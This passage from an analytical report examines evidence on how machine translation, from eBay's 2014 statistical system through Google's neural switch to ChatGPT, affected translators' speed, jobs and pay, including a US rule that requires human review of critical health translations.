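Time to edit can't show how much time the machine saved, because it includes no comparison with unaided translation. Terribile's study of TranslateMedia, another translation company, makes that comparison but covers a shorter period. Between January 2019 and June 2021, 879 freelance translators and revisers worked on 90 million words in 11 language pairs, mostly marketing texts. They translated 66 million words without machine translation and corrected neural output for the other 24 million. In both cases they had access to earlier translations, and a second person revised the result.

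On average, post-editing was 66 percent faster, which cut the time needed by about 40 percent. The table shows the range of speeds for the middle half of jobs, in words per hour, and the share of words that the company had post-edited.

| Language pair | Without machine translation | Post-editing | Share post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 320–680 | 800–1,610 | 25% |
| English to Spanish | 350–890 | 650–1,470 | 25% |
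| English to German | 310–750 | 480–1,310 | 25% |
| English to Finnish | 470–910 | 490–980 | 51% |
| English to Polish | 270–870 | 290–860 | 33% |
| English to Swedish | 780–2,080 | 550–2,070 | 33% |
| All 11 pairs | 330–820 | 530–1,440 | 26% |

French translators were on average 130 percent faster when post-editing than when translating from scratch, while Swedish translators were 7 percent slower. Polish translators were 18 percent faster on average, but only because of a few extremely fast jobs. In one, the post-editor supposedly worked through 9,721 words in an hour while changing about a fifth of the text, a speed close to the limit of how fast anyone can read both the original and the translation. The other 89 percent of Polish post-editing jobs, with such outliers excluded, were on average 4 percent slower than translation from scratch.

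These are ordinary working records, so other differences between the jobs affect the comparison. Managers decided with each client whether to use machine translation, based partly on how well they expected it to work. The texts they chose for it tended to be well structured and repetitive, and would probably have been quicker to translate even without it. The software also deleted pauses of more than two minutes, which removed much of the time people spent on research.

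Revisers had the same job and quality standard whether or not a text had been post-edited, yet they worked 38 percent faster on post-edited texts. Terribile suggests that they may have taken these texts less seriously, or that the texts were better or easier. If easier texts explain the whole difference and sped up the first stage equally, post-editing itself would have made translators only about 20 percent faster (1.66 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.20). This is a rough lower estimate, but it means selection could account for much of the 66 percent speed gain.

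As at Autodesk, the amount of text people changed was a poor predictor of their speed. The correlation was −0.37 when Terribile counted only changes to machine output, and −0.19 when she also counted changes to suggestions from earlier translations.

Translated's averages for the same years were about 2.2 to 2.7 seconds a word, while the middle half of TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs took 2.5 to 6.8 seconds a word. Translated's translators therefore worked at about the speed of TranslateMedia's fastest quarter of jobs, which is consistent with Translated having chosen top performers and excluded the slowest sentences. Two seconds a word isn't a typical speed, though the decline in time to edit may well be real for the profession as a whole.

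TranslateMedia adopted neural translation only in 2018, and in the following years people working without machine translation still handled three-quarters of its words. The company used post-editing most in Finnish, where it barely saved time, and only half as much in French, where it saved the most. Something other than speed therefore determined how much the company used it, perhaps the kinds of text clients sent or what they were willing to accept. Other firms adopted machine translation faster. Memsource, a translation-software company cited by Terribile, described post-editing as the dominant method by 2020.

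### Health care and the refusal of raw output

Some buyers won't accept unedited machine translation even when it is usually right. For example, a dropped "not" in the instructions for a medicine could injure a patient. US law now requires human review in such cases.

The requirement is part of the rules against discrimination in health care. US civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, which includes treating people worse because their English is limited (National Health Law Program, 2024). Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies the ban to health programmes that receive federal money, programmes the government runs itself and the insurance marketplaces created by the act. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published detailed regulations in May 2024.

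Under those regulations, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This list comes from LanguageLine's *Section 1557 New Rule Unveiled to Enhance Nondiscrimination in Health Care*. LanguageLine sells this kind of review, but its list agrees with the department's own account. A clinic could still publish an unreviewed machine translation of its parking directions, but consent forms, discharge instructions and letters about insurance cover would need a reviewer.

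HHS acknowledged when it proposed the rule that machine translation was getting more accurate, but it objected to the consequences of the remaining errors. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the agency's conclusion that every study it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those studies predate the large language models that now lead the rankings, but the rule has no exception for better systems. A hospital has to pay for the same review whether its system is nearly perfect or poor, so it benefits from better output only if the reviewer can work faster.

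Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that HHS repeated the review requirement in a December 2024 letter to health-care organisations. The letter also says that accurate translation has to allow for dialects and regional expressions, which systems in the 2025 Egyptian Arabic test often handled poorly.

The requirement has so far survived a change of government and a court case. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. On 2 June, HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that all the other provisions, including the one on translation, remain in force.

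Enforcement could still weaken, because later in 2026 HHS issued a rule that ends the use of "disparate impact" to determine discrimination under Title VI, the older civil rights law that provides the basis for much of the protection for people with limited English. Under that test, a practice could count as discrimination if it harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines what the change could mean for health care. The duty to have critical translations reviewed is in the separate Section 1557 regulations, and it is unclear whether the new rule will affect how strictly HHS applies it.

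## Natural experiments in online trade and freelance translation

TranslateMedia's managers chose which jobs to give to machine translation, so researchers can't use the company's records to fully separate the effect of the machine from the effect of easier texts. They have a better chance when a company introduces a translation system for only some countries or languages. They can then compare the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group, a method called difference-in-differences.

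Suppose US sellers ship 1,000 parcels a month to Peru and 2,000 to Poland. A website then introduces a new translation system for Peru alone, and shipments rise to 1,300 for Peru and 2,200 for Poland. Exports to Peru grew by 30 percent, while exports to Poland grew by 10 percent without the system. The estimated effect of translation is therefore 1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18, an increase of 18 percent. This estimate assumes that without the new system, exports to both countries would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier months, but they can't use that check to rule out something else affecting exports to Peru when the system was introduced.

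### eBay's translation system of 2014

In May 2014 eBay began using its own system to translate searches by Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America. When a buyer typed *celulares*, the system turned it into "cell phones" and eBay searched its English listings. From July the system also translated the listings' titles into Spanish. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu used eBay's sales records to estimate the effect on US exports.

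The new system replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator, which had turned *celulares* into "cellular" and *ropa femenina* into "clothes female". Three linguists judged both systems' translations of the 500 most common searches, and the share that a majority accepted rose from 84.4 to 91.4 percent. For titles translated into Spanish, the share accepted rose from 82.4 to 90.2 percent and the BLEU score from 41.0 to 45.2, according to the online appendix to the published version (2019). In both cases, the share of rejected translations fell by almost half.

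These gains came from statistical rather than neural translation. *Machine Translation for Global E-Commerce on eBay* (Guha and Heger, 2014) describes a standard phrase-based system that eBay trained partly on its own searches, titles and descriptions. According to *Linguistic QA for MT of User-Generated Content at eBay* (2014), each round of training used more than 300,000 words of post-edited text per language. The gain of four BLEU points was slightly larger than Edinburgh's gain when it switched from statistical to neural systems, although scores for different languages and texts are only roughly comparable.

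Search results can also change greatly with small differences in wording. Guha and Heger give the example of a Russian search that translates equally well as "bags of genuine leather" or "genuine leather bags". The first found 160 items and the second 47,000. A linguist would accept either translation, but the second is far more useful to a shopper, so a modest gain in accepted translations could plausibly have a large effect on sales.

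### From 17.5 to 10.9 percent

The 2018 working paper compared exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with several control groups, over six and twelve months before and after the May launch. The estimates below are differences in logarithms. Most understate the percentage increase by only one or two percentage points, but the 55.3 percent for Brazil corresponds to an increase of about 74 percent.

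| Measure of exports | Control group | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | eBay exports to other countries | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Dollar value | eBay exports to other countries | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Dollar value | All US exports to the same countries | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| Number of items | eBay exports to Brazil | 20.3% | 55.3% |

The working paper put the increase at 17.5 percent, but the version published in *Management Science* in 2019 put it at 10.9 percent. The larger figure includes everything from May onwards, including search translation. The published estimate covers only title translation, which began in July, and compares listings with long and short titles rather than countries. Shoppers who don't read English should gain more from the translation of a long title than a short one. *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, from MIT News, reports that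 exports rose by 1.06 percent for each additional word in the title. At that rate, exports would rise by 10.9 percent for a title of just over ten words, which is presumably how the researchers got the figure.

The comparison of titles is more convincing than the comparison between countries because eBay changed much else in May 2014. On 15 May it launched Spanish and Portuguese versions of its site for 18 Latin American countries, with prices in local currencies, according to Digital Commerce 360's *eBay enters Latin America* (2014). eBay also promised local promotions, and said this was the first time it had offered Latin American shoppers a service in their own language. Over two million of them had already bought from eBay in English and US dollars. The comparison between countries attributes the effects of all these changes to machine translation. It may also use the wrong baseline,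 since some of these shoppers may have gone from no translation to eBay's system, a much bigger change than an upgrade from Bing.

Local currencies and promotions should help short titles as much as long ones, so comparing the two removes most of their effect. Some of it may remain, because promotions could have favoured products like clothes and jewellery, which tend to need longer descriptions than phones. But the estimates held up after controlling for product type. The working paper had also split its estimate by title length. It found a gain of 1.3 percent per word on top of 5.4 percent that didn't depend on title length, and the 5.4 percent could have been due to chance. By that calculation, about 12 of the original 17.5 points came from something related to title length.

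Other checks are weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger gains for cheap items, inexperienced buyers and products without a standard catalogue number, as expected if easier translation caused them. But inexperienced buyers of cheap goods might respond just as readily to prices in their own currency. To test whether more advertising by eBay explained the gains, the researchers looked at new registrations. They found no significant increase, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a rise of about a quarter.

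Brazil is a poor control group. It got a Portuguese site on the same day as its neighbours got theirs. Latin Post's *eBay Launches Spanish, Portuguese Language Websites for Latin American Consumers* (2014) reports that eBay also extended a shipping programme to Brazil that showed buyers the full cost, including taxes and duties. By October eBay was also machine-translating into Portuguese. If the new sites and translation explained the growth in exports, Brazil should have kept up with its neighbours. The gain of about 74 percent relative to Brazil after a year must therefore reflect some other difference between Brazil and its neighbours.

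Growth in online shopping is a less serious rival explanation. The Paypers' *Latin America eBay launches websites for online shoppers* cites a forecast that sales in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina would rise by about 19 percent in 2014. But exports to Latin America weren't already growing faster than exports elsewhere before May, as they should have been if regional growth explained the result.

The best additional evidence comes from Europe, where eBay introduced its system in July 2014 for buyers in France, Italy and Spain, who weren't part of the May launch. British exports to these countries rose 13.9 percent relative to other destinations over six months, and listings gained 0.8 percent per word in the title. In Russia, exports rose 17.1 percent by one comparison and a statistically insignificant 5.8 percent by another, but the annexation of Crimea and the sanctions that followed make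 both figures hard to interpret.

### A one-off upgrade with a growing effect

The effect in Latin America grew slowly. In each of the first four months, from May to August, the estimated gain in exports was about 5 percent and could have been due to chance. It was about 16 percent in September and about 33 percent the following April (converted from logarithms). Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the delay to sellers, who didn't offer many more items abroad until after the first three months. A single improvement in translation can therefore keep increasing exports for a year.

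The slow start fits poorly with the published estimate. If translating titles had immediately raised exports by 10 percent, the gain in August should have been clearly larger than in June, but it was slightly smaller. Each monthly figure has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so an immediate 10 percent increase is still possible.

eBay's experience supports the gradual hypothesis in one respect, because a statistical system already had a measurable economic effect two years before Google's switch. It is less informative about trade as a whole. The working paper cites an estimate that eBay handled 1.38 percent of US exports in the product categories it sells. If its share in Latin America was similar, a 10.9 percent gain would have raised total exports in those categories by about 0.15 percent, even if none of the new sales came at the expense of other sellers. Brynjolfsson told MIT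 News that eBay needed few other changes to benefit from better translation, and that most uses of machine learning take longer to pay off.

### Google's switch to neural translation

Google's switch is a better test of whether a jump in quality made translation suddenly more useful. Google Translate was free before and after, and people reached it in the same ways. Google also made the switch in stages, with different languages changing over at different times from September 2016 through 2017.

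In *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied individual transactions on a large online labour market in 2016 and 2017. They compared translation jobs in languages that Google had switched to neural machine translation with jobs in other languages. They also separated regular translation from transcreation, in which the translator rewrites a text such as an advertising slogan to suit another culture. After the switch, demand for regular translation fell by "economically meaningful magnitudes", but they detected no effect on transcreation.

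The researchers' earlier versions also found a decline. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a seminar abstract, described a "considerable drop" in transactions, with a greater effect on standardised jobs than on creative ones. The working paper *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found the drop both in the market as a whole and for individual translators, so it wasn't only due to people leaving the platform. These versions reported a weaker effect on creative or cultural work, rather than no effect. If transcreation jobs are much rarer than regular ones, a moderate loss there could easily go undetected.

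Publicity is one rival explanation for the drop, since some clients may have tried the service again only because they had read Google's claims about the new system. The staggered dates are less useful for ruling this out because news about a language tended to arrive with its switch. Google also chose which languages to switch first, and large languages with plentiful training data may have had different prospects on the platform regardless of the switch. Other online services moved to neural translation around the same time, so the drop may reflect their improvement as well as Google's.

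Translation jobs can fall even if some of the human work remains. A client who used to order a translation could run the text through Google Translate and hire someone to proofread the result. If the platform lists that job as proofreading, it won't appear in the translation figures, even though the client is still paying a translator, probably at a lower price.

A sharper test would be to compare languages and see whether jobs fell most where machine translation improved most. By Google's own ratings, Chinese to English gained almost twice as much as French to English. A proportionally larger fall in Chinese jobs would be hard to explain by publicity.

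The drop in freelance jobs is compatible with Google's usage totals, which show no acceleration after 2016. Most people who used Google Translate wanted only the gist and would never have paid a freelancer. The clients who left the platform needed somewhat better translations than the old system could produce. They could have been a tiny fraction of Google's users but a large share of the freelance market. For them, quality jumped on the day Google switched their language to the new system. Of the three events, Google's switch is therefore the strongest evidence that machine translation became useful suddenly. However, the data begin in 2016, so they can't show whether earlier statistical systems had already been taking jobs away more slowly.

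### ChatGPT and freelance earnings

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Yilmaz and colleagues studied the same market as before and found that ChatGPT reduced demand substantially more than Google's switch had, and that transcreation now lost work too. In their working paper, they had used evidence on ChatGPT from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, so the later comparison of the two technologies in one market is much more direct.

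Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, compared translators with other freelancers on a popular platform. They used construction designers as the control group, reasoning that ChatGPT could do little of that work. After matching freelancers across the groups by experience, prices and client ratings, they had a sample of 2,276 people. They measured jobs and earnings from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. The table converts some of their estimates to percentages.

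| Market | Change in jobs | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and localisation | −9% | −30% |
| Professional and business writing | −8% | −32% |
| Web development | +6% | +67% |
| Corporate and contract law | +13% | +67% |
| Marketing and brand strategy | +21% | +249% |
| Photography | +24% | +177% |

Most of the loss for translators came quickly. They already had 7 percent fewer jobs in January 2023, and the gap widened to about 12 percent by September and October. The loss was at least as large when the same months of the two years are compared, so the different seasons covered before and after the release don't explain it.

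The gains for photographers and marketers suggest a problem with the control group, because a chatbot is unlikely to have almost tripled photographers' earnings within a year. Construction designers may have had a bad 2023, which would make every other market look better than it was. The groups had moved in parallel before November 2022, but construction could still have slumped afterward. If it did, some or all of the web developers' gain is not real, and translators lost more than the estimates show. Compared with the median of the 13 markets in the study, translators' jobs fell by about 17 percent. However, a different control group, in which designers are weighted to match translators' earlier path, gave losses of only 5 percent in jobs and 15 percent in earnings.

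The direction of the effect is also much more reliable than its size. Translators on the platform took a job in only about one month in five, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added something, presumably one, to every figure before taking logarithms. If so, the 9 percent fall applies to the number of jobs plus one. For a translator with the platform's average of 0.43 jobs a month, that sum would fall from 1.43 to 1.30, so the number of jobs would fall to 0.30, or by 30 percent. For earnings, the result also depends on the currency unit. If translators went from one $300 job to none in six of every hundred months, and nothing else changed, the calculation would show a fall of 29 percent with earnings in dollars and 46 percent with earnings in cents.

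Experienced translators appeared to lose the most work. Those who had completed more jobs than the median before ChatGPT lost about 14 percent of their jobs, while the others lost about 4 percent. Qiao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT made experience less valuable, or that experienced translators expected conditions to worsen and left. A simpler possibility is that translators who rarely had work had few jobs to lose.

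The abrupt loss of work after ChatGPT's release reflects the suddenness of the release and the tool's wider range of uses more than better translation of ordinary text. Free neural translation was already six years old when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in 2023 ChatGPT translated about as well as commercial systems only when it used the newer GPT-4 model. But ChatGPT could also follow instructions. A client could ask it to translate a slogan, make it funnier and shorten it to five words, which may be why transcreation lost work to ChatGPT but not detectably to Google. ChatGPT also quickly became famous and grew to a reported 100 million monthly users.

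### The inflection-point model

Qiao and colleagues built a model to explain why translators lost and web developers gained. In the model, AI lets freelancers do each job more cheaply but also lets some clients do without them. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), keeps this model and its main conclusions.

Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, from 0 to 1. Each of *n* identical freelancers has a cost of (1 − *a*)*c* per job, so AI that does half the tasks halves the cost. Clients pay a price of

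*p* = *S*(*a*) − *b* × (total number of jobs),

where *S*(*a*), the market potential, falls as AI improves and more clients use it directly. Each freelancer chooses how many jobs to take, knowing that more work on the market lowers the price for everyone. Economists call this Cournot competition. Solving for the most profitable number of jobs gives

*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)],

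and each freelancer's profit is *b* × *q*². When *a* rises slightly, the cost per job falls at the rate *c*, while the market potential falls at the rate −*S*′(*a*). Freelancers gain as long as the saving is larger. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, as word spreads and companies build more convenient tools. At some level of AI, the two rates are equal. This is the inflection point, and every further improvement hurts freelancers.

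In an invented example with nine freelancers, *b* = 1, *c* = 40 and *S*(*a*) = 100 − 80*a*², the inflection point is at *a* = 0.25.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 25% | 30 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 42 |
| 50% | 20 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 75% | 10 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |

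AI improves by the same amount in each row, but freelancers do better after the first step and worse after every later one. In this model, steady progress can therefore start to hurt freelancers without any jump in quality. The change at the inflection point is gradual because profits level off before they fall. An abrupt loss would require a large improvement, or a sudden release, that carried AI well past that point.

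### Do the data test the model?

The results fit the model, as almost any results would, because its assumptions guarantee that each occupation has exactly one inflection point and nobody measured where those points were beforehand. Any occupation that gained from ChatGPT can therefore be classed as short of its inflection point, and any that lost as past it. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes no quantitative predictions.

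It does rule out one sequence, in which an occupation first loses from AI and then gains from better AI. To test this, the researchers estimated separate effects for ChatGPT's original release and for the arrival of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. None of the 13 markets followed that sequence, but only three (translation, writing, and language tutoring and interpretation) had lost jobs after the first release. If each of those three had been equally likely to gain or lose after the second, all three would have lost again about one time in eight.

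Four markets gained at first and then lost, which Qiao and colleagues interpret as AI crossing the inflection point. For corporate law and community management, the second effect on jobs was small and could easily have been due to chance. For information security and financial planning, the evidence was only slightly stronger. Slow adoption could also produce a second loss even if GPT-4 had no effect, since clients who heard about ChatGPT in December may not have relied on it until spring. The researchers suggest such a delay to explain why translators' losses grew.

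The model's prediction about prices is easier to prove wrong. In the model, as the table shows, the price per job falls throughout, even while freelancers are gaining, because competition forces them to pass part of the saving on to clients. Yet web developers' earnings apparently rose by 67 percent while their number of jobs rose by 6 percent, which would mean 56 percent more money per job. These figures contradict the model if taken literally, but the problem with months of zero earnings makes that unsafe. Comparing prices for similar jobs directly would be a fairer test.

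The Google study provides another check on the model, because it covers an earlier improvement in the same occupation. If regular translation lost jobs in 2016 and 2017, it had already passed its inflection point by then, five years or more before ChatGPT. Transcreation seems to have passed its own point later. The model would predict that order, since AI could do less of a transcreation job. The model also implies that some earlier improvement brought translators more work by making them cheaper to hire. Post-editing cut the time per word before 2016, but neither study covers enough earlier years to show whether demand grew as a result.

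### How far a freelance platform represents the market

Freelance platforms are among the first places where a fall in demand would show up. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that ordinary employment contracts bundle many tasks together, including meetings and email, and can't adjust quickly. A client who hires a freelancer for one document can choose not to hire anyone for the next.

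*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of companies' spending, found that firms that had relied more on online labour marketplaces were more likely to replace that labour with AI. The firms that had relied on them most spent about three cents on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on freelancers. The paper cautions that this substitution within firms is weak evidence about total demand for labour, which could still rise.

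The early effects on employees in general were much smaller. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch, although employers had already begun to reorganise tasks. Their study doesn't examine translators separately, and translators may be more exposed than most.

Even for translators, data from one platform cover only part of their work. The average translator in Qiao and colleagues' data earned $112 a month from translation there, far too little to live on in most countries. Someone who lost a third of that income may have lost part of a side income, or may have replaced it with agency work that the platform didn't record.

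## Translators' employment, pay and own accounts

National employment statistics cover much more of the profession than one freelance platform's records. In the longest useful series, which is American, employment growth slowed years before neural translation arrived and picked up again during the switch to it, but employment began to fall before ChatGPT was released.

### Employment in the United States

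The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about the interpreters and translators on their payrolls. It counted 18,600 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The table combines figures from the May 2004, May 2007 and May 2011 editions with later Bureau figures reproduced in WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary*. Pay is not adjusted for inflation.

| Period (May to May) | Employees at start and end | Change in jobs per year | Change in median pay per year |
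|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 25,410 to 33,680 | +9.8% | +3.5% |
| 2007–2011 | 33,680 to 47,950 | +9.2% | +4.2% |
| 2011–2015 | 47,950 to 49,650 | +0.9% | 0.0% |
| 2015–2019 | 49,650 to 58,870 | +4.4% | +4.1% |
| 2019–2021 | 58,870 to 52,170 | −5.9% | −2.7% |
| 2021–2025 | 52,170 to 52,060 | about 0% | +5.2% |

Employment growth slowed abruptly between 2011 and 2015, when Google Translate was still a statistical system. It recovered to more than 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2019, a period that included the switch to neural translation. Employment peaked in 2019, fell in 2020 and 2021, and has hardly changed since, so almost all of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

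The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) dates the slowdown to around 2010 and puts translators' share of all US employment almost 20 percent below its peak. The number of jobs fell by 12 percent between 2019 and 2025, but the share fell further because the rest of the workforce grew. The newspaper links the slowdown to Google Translate and the later fall to newer AI tools, including large language models. Language models can't explain the drop in jobs, which was over by May 2021, though they may explain why translation jobs haven't recovered since 2022.

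The pandemic is another possible explanation for the drop, since it closed many of the schools and courts where interpreters work. Part of the drop may also be an artefact of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods. The Bureau introduced a new job classification between 2019 and 2021 and a new estimation method in 2021. It also combines six half-yearly surveys in each estimate, so a sudden change in employment would appear spread over about three years. *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey*, an article from the Bureau, warns that the published estimates are not designed for comparisons over time. The slowdown after 2011 is too large for these problems to explain. If employment had kept growing at its earlier rate, there would have been about 68,000 employees in 2015, over 18,000 more than the Bureau estimated.

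The Bureau also counts translators, who work with text, together with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, so a rise in the number of interpreters could hide a fall in the number of translators. According to *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, schools and general hospitals employed 29 percent of the combined group. Much of the work there is probably interpreting, which software for written text hardly affects.

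The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau's wider count, which includes them, was 68,200 in 2016 and 78,300 in 2023, as Slator reported at the time of each release. It was down to 73,900 for 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. Between 2023 and 2025, the self-employed share fell from 32 to 28 percent, or from about 25,000 people to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. The recent loss was therefore almost entirely among the self-employed, which is consistent with the studies of freelance platforms.

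The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of interpreters and translators would grow 18 percent in the decade from 2016 and about 20 percent in the decade from 2021. It lowered its projections after large language models arrived, and the latest, for 2025 to 2035, is 2 percent. The Bureau attributes the remaining growth partly to demand for sign language interpreters and says that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases.

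### Google Translate and local labour markets

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, tested whether Google Translate held back translators' jobs. Google released the service as a phone app in 2010, and people took it up faster in some places than in others. The researchers compared 695 US local labour markets, using searches for Google Translate to measure adoption. Translator employment did worse where adoption was higher. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of a lecture on the study, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less job growth for each 1 percent increase in use.

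A simple comparison like this can reverse cause and effect. If translators leave a city, its residents may turn to Google Translate because they can't find anyone to hire. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many people adopt the service but has no other connection to translators' jobs. Suppose, hypothetically, that fast mobile internet reached some cities early because of their terrain. Researchers could estimate how much extra use of Google Translate the faster internet caused, then check whether that extra use alone was associated with fewer translator jobs.

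The negative relationship held in this test and in a series of placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. An instrument works only if it has no other connection to the outcome, and data can't fully confirm that. In the invented example, faster internet might also help local firms hire translators in other cities.

In an essay for the foundation Convoco, Frey estimates that Google Translate's total effect was about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The figure counts jobs that employers never created, not dismissals. Comparing it with the official series gives only a rough idea of how much of the slowdown it would explain, because the study used a different survey to count translators. If the number of employees had kept rising by 3,200 a year, as it did from 2004 to 2011, there would have been 35,000 more of them in 2023 than there were, and Google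 Translate would account for four-fifths of that gap. If the number had kept rising at the same percentage rate, the gap would have been 91,000, and Google Translate would account for less than a third of it.

Bureau Works' *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators* objects that searches reflect the behavior of the wrong people. The average person uses Google Translate to read a web page, but large companies pay for most translation, and they buy it through procurement departments and long-term contracts. Bureau Works sells translation software to such companies, and its description of the market is plausible.

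The objection is a good reason to doubt the figure of 28,000, but a weaker reason to doubt that there was an effect. If searches were unrelated to paid translation, jobs should not have differed consistently between areas with many searches and areas with few. A measure that tracks business use only loosely will usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Small businesses, such as a restaurant that needs a menu in Spanish, may use the same free service as the public. For the result to be false, searches would have to be more common in places where something else was limiting translators' employment. Immigration is the most obvious candidate, but it should increase both searches and employment, since newcomers search for translations and need interpreters.

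A more serious problem for the total is that translators and their customers may be in different areas. If a company in Ohio stops buying translations from an agency in New York, the job disappears in New York. A comparison of local areas would miss that loss or attribute it to the wrong place.

Searches by the public are better suited to the study's other question, whether employers still want staff who know languages. An employee who reads the occasional email in German needs only the gist, which the free service can provide. Frey reports that areas with heavy use of machine translation had significantly fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The declines were smaller in information technology and engineering. People who wanted only the gist of a text rarely hired translators, but their employers may have hired bilingual staff, so demand for language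 skills is one of the few measures that could reflect the economic effect of gisting.

Both results are averages over a period that includes six years of statistical translation and seven of mostly neural translation. They are evidence that machine translation affected jobs, but they don't show how much of the effect came before 2016. The period starts with the 2010 app, which mainly made an existing service easier to reach, so the start date doesn't mark an improvement in quality.

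### Vacancies during the switch to neural systems

Data on job advertisements cover the years of the switch to neural translation more closely. *Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023), a paper for the OECD, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Demand stayed roughly constant, according to the OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023). If neural translation had replaced employees at once, vacancies should have fallen in 2017 or 2018.

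Lightcast, which supplied the data, drew a more optimistic conclusion. In its *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), one of its economists said translators were using AI to get more done. A constant number of vacancies is consistent with that, but also with a market that would have grown without machine translation. Employers advertise staff jobs, while many agencies send work directly to freelancers they already know, so the fall in freelance translation jobs after Google's switch, which happened in the same years, would not appear in these data.

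Employers did change the skills they asked for. In the English-speaking countries, the share of job advertisements that mentioned general skills such as communication and teamwork rose from 47 percent in 2015 to around 70 percent in 2019. The share that mentioned digital skills rose only from 26 to 33 percent. Employers also sought post-editing skills, so some were already hiring people to correct machine output.

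### Pay per year and pay per word

Official figures show that US interpreters' and translators' pay has slowly fallen relative to other workers' pay. Their median pay was 25 percent above the median for all workers in 2016 and 18 percent above it in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, their median pay rose by 16 percent, while pay in a typical occupation rose by 24.5 percent. The Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now below the economy-wide average, but it may be comparing them with the mean, which a minority of very high earners pull up.

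Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023) reports that the number of US interpreters and translators rose by 19 percent between 2010 and 2021, while their median pay fell by 8 percent after inflation. The pay figure depends heavily on the choice of final year. Before adjusting for inflation, median pay fell by 6 percent in 2021, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its method, and rose by 9 percent in 2022. Most or all of the decline since 2010 therefore comes from 2021.

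Even if these figures were exact, they would leave out much of the damage. They exclude the self-employed. The Bureau also calculates annual pay by multiplying hourly pay by 2,080 hours, a full working year, so an employee whose hours are halved at the same rate still counts as earning a full year's pay.

Freelance translators usually earn a rate per word or, for subtitles, per minute of video. When agencies introduce post-editing, they lower the rate because they expect the work to go faster. Arle Lommel of the market research firm CSA told Understanding AI that post-editing typically costs clients about 60 percent as much as ordinary translation. One translator of legal, financial and academic texts told the Financial Times that agencies had cut rates per word by about half. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that a large agency had cut its rate from $5 to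 $1.50 a minute.

| Example | Rate compared with full translation | Speed needed to earn the same per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Typical price to clients, 2023 | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Legal, financial and academic texts | about 50% | 2 times |
| Television subtitles into Czech | 30% | 3.3 times |

At the agency TranslateMedia, post-editors worked 66 percent faster on average, which would almost exactly make up for being paid 60 percent of the full rate. At half the full rate, they would earn 17 percent less per hour, and at the subtitle agency's rate, about half as much as before. Some of the 66 percent probably reflects easier texts, in which case many translators would earn less per hour even at 60 percent. Clients and agencies can therefore take all the financial benefit of a useful system, and sometimes translators earn less than they did without it.

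Translators' bargaining power affects how they fare as much as the software does. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes poorly paid post-editing that platforms impose on translators without negotiation, and attributes the harm less to machine translation than to how companies build it into the work. In April 2023, a collective agreement in Finland set minimum rates for self-employed film and television translators. The OECD cites the agreement as an effort to stop the work from losing value.

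### What translators report

Some people in the business say that language models changed little, because machines were already serious competition. Marc Eybert-Guillon, who runs a company that adapts video games for foreign markets, told Understanding AI in 2023 that translators had been "in danger" for ten years and still hadn't been replaced. Mark Hemming, a translator in Britain, thought that rates had stayed largely the same for 10 or 12 years, though well-paid work had become harder to find. A June 2024 article from Michigan Public argued that computers had translated well between major languages for quite a while, and that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened.

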